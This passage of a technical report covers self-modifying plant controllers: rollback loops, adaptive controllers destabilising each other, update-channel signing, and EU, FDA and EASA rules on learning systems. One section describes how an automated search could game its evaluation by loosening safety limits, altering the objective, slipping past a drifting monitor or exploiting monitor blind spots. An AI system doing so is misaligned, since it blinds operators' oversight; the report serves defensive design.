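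Automatic rollback can also start a loop. The supervisor withdraws a bad replacement, the old fault triggers the alarm again, and the search proposes the same replacement because its simulation score has not changed. The supervisor should block a withdrawn candidate until someone has explained why it failed, and switch to the fallback after a set number of failed replacements. Every rollback is a switch, so the dwell-time bound still applies.

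### Adaptive systems that chase each other

Controllers that are safe individually can become unstable when they adapt together. In an invented example, three pumps feed one pipe that should carry 10 litres a second. Every hour, each pump's adaptive controller measures the shortfall and raises its own base flow by 90% of it. This rule is sensible for a pump on its own, because it shrinks a shortfall of 1 litre a second to 0.1 after one hour and 0.01 after two.

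When n pumps adapt at the same moment, the shortfall e changes to

e(next) = (1 − 0.9n) e

With two pumps, a shortfall of 1 becomes a surplus of 0.8, and the flow oscillates before settling. With three, the same shortfall becomes a surplus of 1.7 and then a shortfall of 2.9. Each controller responds correctly to what it measures, but that measurement also includes the other controllers' corrections. All three controllers would pass a simulation of one pump with the other two held constant.

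Neighbouring junctions can also keep replacing their signal plans even though the total traffic has not changed. A new plan at one junction may release cars in larger groups, and the next junction's supervisor then searches for a plan to suit them. If that plan creates a queue that reaches back to the first junction, the first supervisor starts another search.

Taking turns solves the problem for the pumps. If only one controller adapts each hour, the shortfall falls to a thousandth of its original size after three hours. Smaller corrections of 30% instead of 90% also work, because the three pumps together then remove 90% of the shortfall at once, but the designer has to know how many pumps there are. Where one system has to react quickly, its neighbours can adapt much more slowly, so that each can treat the other as nearly constant.

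Changing connected systems one at a time becomes slow when every change needs an observation period. If 30 connected junctions each need an undisturbed week, each can change only once every 30 weeks. Operators of large networks will probably have to divide their systems into groups that hardly affect each other and let one system in each group change at a time. Rolling back one system may also require rolling back neighbours that have adapted to its new version, and grouping limits how far this spreads.

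### What the search must not alter

If a search can change the rules used to evaluate its candidates, changing those rules may be the easiest way to get a high score. Four components therefore need protection.

| Component | What can go wrong if the search alters it |
|---|---|
| Safety limits | A looser limit lets a candidate score better by running the plant closer to danger |
| Monitor | A faulty candidate no longer raises an alarm |
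| Fallback controller | The recoverable region no longer matches the controller that has to stay inside it |
| Objective | The score improves while the plant does not |

The objective includes how the supervisor measures performance. Suppose the supervisor counts waiting time only for cars that have reached a detector near the stop line. If the search could choose which detectors to include, it could lower the measured delay by ignoring the busiest approach, even though the cars would wait as long as before.

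Write protection is the simplest defence. The search program can write only to the store of candidates, and the protected components run on separate hardware where the budget allows. The protection must also cover slow, automatic changes. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm when a gain exceeds last month's average by 20%, and recalculate that average every month. A gain that grows by 10% a month would more than double in eight months without triggering the alarm, because the average rises with it.

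A search can also find a monitor's blind spots without altering the monitor. If alarms reduce a candidate's fitness, selection favours both safe candidates and dangerous ones that the monitor misses. One remedy is to keep a second monitor out of the search and use it only in the release test, which should also use new scenarios.

Protected components can still be changed. NASA's F-15 team had to loosen the command limiter after severe simulated damage, and Maderbacher and colleagues' supervisor repairs its own fallback, though only with verified patches. Changes to protected components that lack such a proof should need approval from people who do not depend on the search's success.

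Dai and colleagues treat this as a question of organisation as much as modelling. Their description of an autonomous system includes how much it may do, which decisions it may commit to alone, how people can override it and how tight its limits are. For a controller that can replace itself, the authority to commit to decisions alone needs the most care. A supervisor that may only propose a new controller needs less assurance than one that may install it, and one that may also widen its own limits in effect has no fixed limits.

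### Securing the update channel

Anyone who can install a controller can control the plant, so an attacker who gains access to the update channel does not need to find a flaw in the operating controller. The attacker may also be able to replace the monitor and the fallback. Staff have less reason to notice a malicious update when the system frequently accepts automatic updates.

In *digital signing*, the developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the program, and the plant checks the signature with the matching public key before installation. The check fails if someone has altered the program. The signature should also cover the settings, the model's parameters and the list of compatible components, because a correct program with a false safety limit is as dangerous as an altered one.

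A valid signature proves where a program came from, but not that it is any good. If the search program holds the release key, the plant will accept even its bad candidates. The key therefore belongs on a separate system that signs a program only after it has passed the tests. For high-risk changes, the plant can require signatures from both the test team and the operator, so that one stolen key or careless person is not enough to get a bad program accepted.

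Signing also complicates rollback, because an old version with a known security hole still has a valid signature and an attacker may try to reinstall it. Many systems reject any version older than the current one, but this also blocks legitimate rollbacks. A new signed permission for one specific earlier version solves this problem. In an emergency, operators need a faster way to switch the plant to the fallback controller, but it should not let them skip the checks on new software.

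The log should record every proposal, test result, approval, installation and rollback, with the exact versions of the controller and its monitor. It belongs on a separate machine that can add entries but not change them. Dai and colleagues point out that safe organisations learn from near misses and trace failures back to their causes. If a controller has changed 40 times since the last inspection, a complete log may be the only way to find out which version was running during an accident.

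None of this protects the data an adaptive controller learns from. An attacker who can influence the traffic or sensor readings may steer the search towards a bad plan, which then passes through the update channel with valid signatures.

### What current rules allow

Regulators have mostly dealt with repeated changes by asking developers to define them in advance. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, allows high-risk systems to keep learning after sale. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes to the system or its performance that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers of these systems to remove or reduce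 the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

The high-risk category covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, among other uses. It could include a learned traffic-light controller if a failure would endanger people. The duties for this category do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

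The United States has the most detailed scheme for changes specified in advance, but only for medical devices. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan with three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan with the device's marketing application. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

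The plan can cover both changes that software makes automatically and those that need a person's decision (National Law Review, *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance*). For automatic updates, Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) highlights their expected frequency and guardrails on their range. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) notes that a plan should contain a limited number of modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. These three sources describe versions that predate the current final guidance, which the FDA issued in August 2025. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the August version is not binding, keeps changes within the device's intended use and requires a new submission for changes outside the plan.

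A hypothetical plan for an insulin pump would allow the manufacturer to retrain the glucose forecast every three months if its error on a fixed set of patients does not grow. The maximum dose would stay the same, and a version for a new group of patients would need its own application. Approval of the plan would therefore cover a procedure and a range of outcomes, and the plan's value would depend on whether the fixed tests would catch a bad forecast.

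Aircraft developers can draw on ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it in 2021 to cover aircraft systems in general. It describes how to surround a complex function, such as a learned controller, with a safety monitor, a switch and recovery functions that developers can assure by established methods. This design is close to Simplex, and in principle it lets a developer replace the complex function without rebuilding all the evidence for the parts around it. The standard does not authorise an aircraft to fly, and an aviation authority still has to accept it as evidence. ASTM reviews its standards at least every five years, so the 2021 edition is due for review in 2026 and developers should check for a newer one.

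European aviation guidance is more restrictive. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, not those that learn in operation. EASA also initially planned to exclude learned components, even frozen ones, from the two most critical levels of airborne software. It also ruled out lowering the assurance level of items inside learned components. This seems to limit the credit a developer could claim for a monitor around a learned controller, and that credit is the main attraction of F3269.

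The guidance is changing, but Europe had no binding aviation rule for learning in operation as of September 2026. EASA proposed its first rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency had not yet published its responses by September. A second, planned proposal would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

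In June 2026, EASA published a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, for which the human user may be remote or absent. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself allow learning in flight, because a developer can train a controller that way on the ground and then freeze it.

### Bounded online change or offline approval

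Frozen controllers have a strong practical advantage because their test results apply to a fixed version. As Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, aviation developers must trace each software function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. If the controllers on 500 aircraft each keep learning, they soon become 500 different controllers, and an investigator may be unable to reproduce the one that failed. Offline approval also gives engineers time to recalibrate the monitor and test neighbouring systems together.

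A frozen controller can become unsafe or inefficient when conditions change, as a fixed signal plan does when traffic grows. If approval takes months, the plant is left with an unsuitable controller in the meantime, and staff may work around it. Adjusting the controller within fixed bounds while it runs can correct such problems in minutes.

The plans that the FDA and the AI Act allow lie between these positions, and they are most convincing when engineers can test the whole permitted range. Prothmann's signal plans come close to meeting this condition because their encoding rules out invalid plans. If a neural network may change any of its weights, there are far too many possible combinations to test, even with a limit of 5% on each weight. Approval would then have to rest on limits to the network's commands and on a verified fallback.

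Changing a controller within set limits while it runs is therefore reasonable if an independent safety layer can keep the plant safe for as long as necessary and the worst permitted controller would cause only delay or waste. Where the fallback works only for a limited time, as with the insulin pump, the permitted changes should be much smaller. Without a dependable fallback, changes should require offline approval, even if performance suffers somewhat.

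Severe damage in flight is the hardest exception. If the approved controller can no longer fly the aircraft and no fallback can land it, waiting for approval means losing the aircraft, so an untested adaptation only has to be better than a near-certain crash. Regulators could approve such an emergency mode in advance, with a strict test for when it may start and a requirement to ground the aircraft afterwards. The test would have to be very reliable, because a false alarm would put a healthy aircraft under an unproven controller.
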